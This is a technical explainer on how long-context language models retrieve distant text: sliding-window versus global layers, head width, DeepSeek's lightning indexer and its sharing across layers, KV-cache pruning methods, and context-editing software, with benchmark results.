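Many recent models save computation by restricting a large share of their layers to a short window of recent tokens. In gpt-oss, these local layers have a window of 128 tokens and alternate with global layers, which can attend to the whole context. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 39 local layers and only 9 global ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a successor that still mixes 128-token local layers with global ones.

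The arrangement of local and global layers determines where retrieval over long distances can happen. A local layer can move information forward by at most about 128 tokens, so all 39 local layers of MiMo-V2-Flash together could move a fact only about 5,000 tokens. For a question about something 100,000 tokens back, at least one of the nine global layers has to bring the information closer. Any head that retrieves directly from that distance must be in a global layer, regardless of how the model was trained.

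Restricting most layers doesn't necessarily make retrieval worse. Xiaomi compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on long-context tests, including its own version of NoLiMa:

| Attention layers | NoLiMa | RULER, 32,000 tokens | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All global | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Mixed, with 128-token windows | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Mixed, with 512-token windows | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

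Surprisingly, the longer window did much worse. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a very short window forces the local layers to concentrate on nearby text and leave distant information to the global layers, while a longer one makes this division less clear. The scores alone can't confirm this, but one could check it by measuring whether the global layers of the 512-token version contain fewer or weaker retrieval heads. Xiaomi also cautions that the findings come from its particular model size, data and training.

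The local layers can still influence what the global layers retrieve, because they write to the same residual stream that the global layers read from. The design determines which layers can reach distant text, but those layers learn what to retrieve from it during training.

### Fewer, wider heads

Head width also affects retrieval. Tokui and colleagues found that 3-billion-parameter models retrieved better with a few wide heads than with many narrow ones, but they trained only one model of each design at that size. They trained each 0.6-billion-parameter design three times, and the average RULER score was 31.3 with 128-dimension heads and 41.2 with 512-dimension heads. Scores varied between runs of the same design, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 5.9, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

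Wider heads could help either by matching queries and keys more precisely or by copying more content. Tokui and colleagues tested these separately by widening either the queries and keys or the values, while keeping the number of heads the same. Models with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values scored 37.8. Models with the reverse arrangement scored 31.3, no better than the narrow design. Narrow heads therefore seem to be limited mainly in choosing which position to read.

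After training, both designs had about the same number of retrieval heads. In the small models, about 7 of the 96 narrow heads with full attention were retrieval heads, compared with 6 of the 24 wide ones. Each wide head has four times as many dimensions as a narrow one, so the wide models devoted far more of their attention parameters to retrieval.

A further experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from outside the attention heads. Tokui and colleagues trained the models first on texts of about 4,000 tokens and then on texts of about 262,000. When they froze the query, key, value and output matrices for the second stage, the wide-headed models still gained 7.4 points, while the narrow-headed ones gained nothing. Letting the matrices change added only about two points for either kind of model. The wide-headed models must have improved mainly through changes to other parts, such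 as the MLPs and the starting vectors of tokens, which determine what the matrices receive. So the shape of a head can limit how well retrieval works even when the learning happens in other parts of the model.

### A component that selects what to read

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built an explicit selector into its models. DeepSeek (2025) describes the method, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in its report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. It adds a small component, the lightning indexer, to every layer. For each new token, the layer works as follows:

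1. The indexer computes several small queries and a weight for each of them from the current token.
2. It compares these queries with a small key for every earlier token and combines the results into one score per token.
3. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. The ordinary attention heads compute their weights over those tokens and can't read any others.

The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

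I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) × max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))

where the sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Suppose there are two of these heads, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A token whose dot products with the two queries are 4 and −2 scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. A token with dot products of 1 and 5 scores 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2. If the current token had weights of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the scores would be 0.8 and 4.2, and the second token would rank higher.

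DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate attention that the model already had. It started from an earlier model with full attention and froze everything except the new indexers. For each token, it added up the attention weights of all heads in a layer and rescaled the totals to sum to one. It then trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to match this distribution. In a second stage of 15,000 steps, DeepSeek trained all parts while the model attended only to the selected tokens. The main model learned to predict text, and the indexer still learned only to match the main model's attention.

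In a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the indexer excludes more than 98 per cent of the text at each layer. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the earlier model on short or long texts.

The indexer meets part of the definition of a controller because it determines what other components can read, and does so for every task. If it leaves out the one sentence that answers a question, no head in that layer can retrieve that sentence directly. But the heads still select from the 2,048 tokens it keeps, which is enough to hold all the poems in a short conversation, and the indexer excludes nothing when the prompt is shorter than that.

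The indexer learned its selection criteria from the attention heads, and its queries come from the same residual stream as theirs, so whatever mechanism represents the request at the current token also guides the indexer. It is closer to a fast approximation of the model's existing selection than to a new source of control. After the second stage of training, though, the indexer may also influence the attention heads. DeepSeek compares the indexer's distribution with that of the attention heads only over the selected tokens, so if the indexer repeatedly fails to select a useful token, the comparison provides no direct signal to correct the mistake.

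Each layer also has its own indexer, although the indexers mostly agree. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, found that indexers in adjacent layers select 70 to 100 per cent of the same tokens. In a 30-billion-parameter model, they removed three-quarters of the indexers and let the affected layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, with negligible loss of quality. Without retraining the model, they had to choose which indexers to keep, because some layers, particularly early ones, needed a fresh selection, and removing indexers at regular intervals hurt performance. They report similar preliminary results after removing half the indexers from GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from 2026 that also uses DeepSeek's method.

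*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested how far this sharing can go in DeepSeek-V3.2. Keeping an eighth of the indexers changed scores on three long-context benchmarks by less than one point. Keeping only one in 32 lowered the LongBench v2 score by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 if the remaining indexers had extra training to serve several layers. These results suggest that one selection can serve many layers, but that using almost the same selection throughout the model reduces performance somewhat. This makes sense if later layers look for things that earlier layers have only just identified, as in a lookback.

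### Which heads need the whole cache?

Other methods leave the model's attention largely unchanged but limit what its heads can read from the cache. DuoAttention (2024) keeps the full cache only for retrieval heads and gives the other heads just the attention sinks and the most recent tokens. If this works, most heads don't need direct access to distant text.

Zhou and colleagues, whose briefly retrained model nearly matched the original on RULER, divided the heads in a similar way. Their local heads, 85 per cent of the total, could read only the latest 8,192 tokens and four sink tokens. They also compared their method with RazorAttention, which needs no retraining, keeping the full cache for the same proportion of heads in both. RazorAttention averaged 53.0 on 16 tasks from LongBench, a long-context benchmark, compared with 53.8 for full attention. But on MuSiQue, where the model has to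 combine facts from several passages, it scored 29.2, compared with 38.3 for full attention.

The small average loss supports the view that a minority of heads does most of the long-range retrieval. The failure on MuSiQue suggests that multi-step questions depend on additional heads, or on heads that the selection procedure missed. The success of Zhou and colleagues' own method doesn't rule this out, because retraining can move a function from one head to another. Their result shows that 15 per cent of the heads can be enough after retraining, not that the original model used only those. Because their local window covers the last 8,192 tokens, the test also provides little evidence about retrieval within that range.

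For the retrieval heads, Zhou and colleagues select tokens with an indexer that uses only 16 dimensions. It found over 90 per cent of the relevant tokens, so a trained head seems to need little information for a first search, even though wide heads help a model learn to retrieve. Choosing how many tokens to select is harder. They found that the 2,048 highest-ranked tokens received only 64 per cent of a retrieval head's attention. A fixed limit of 4,096 performed badly on RULER at 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek's models work with a limit of 2,048, perhaps because they trained on a further 944 billion tokens under that limit and could adapt their attention to it.

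### Software that edits the context

Programs that run a language model can delete old messages, replace them with summaries or bring back text that no longer fits in the context window. The model card for gpt-oss, for example, tells developers to remove the model's reasoning about earlier replies as a conversation continues. The model itself can't remove text, because a later token can't erase anything in the cache.

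Deleting a passage's cache entries may not remove every trace of it, because the keys and values of later tokens may already contain information from the passage. To remove all of that information, the software has to delete the passage from the text and process all the later text again.

Oskin's system, which lets an unmodified model draw on texts of up to a million tokens, has a similar problem when it restores text. It keeps the latest 8,192 tokens in place, stores the keys and values of everything older outside the model's working cache, and indexes them by unusual words. When a question arrives, the software looks up the question's unusual words and loads the sentences that contain them into a reserved part of the context before the model processes the question. If several similar passages compete, the model doesn't read one that is loaded after the question. So when the model writes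 a new unusual word, the software loads the matching sentences and has the model reprocess everything from the start of the question.

On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.8 with this system, 69.9 with ordinary full attention, and 14.8 with only the latest 8,192 tokens. A simple word index can thus take over much of the selection on this benchmark, where questions often share words with the passages needed to answer them. The system did less well with Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, which scored 67.8 instead of 75.5. On questions that required two lookups, that model's score fell from 91 to 66, mostly because it failed at the first lookup and so never produced the word needed for the second. The software and the model share control here, because the software determines what the model can read but uses the words the model writes to choose what to load next.

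Such software can also make a model's test scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test with one harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 90 per cent with another that also manages its context. The weights are the same, so they can't explain the 30-point difference.

Context management may not explain all of the difference either, because two harnesses can also differ in their instructions and in how many attempts and how much reasoning they allow. Measuring the effect of context management alone would require turning it on and off within a single harness while keeping everything else the same.
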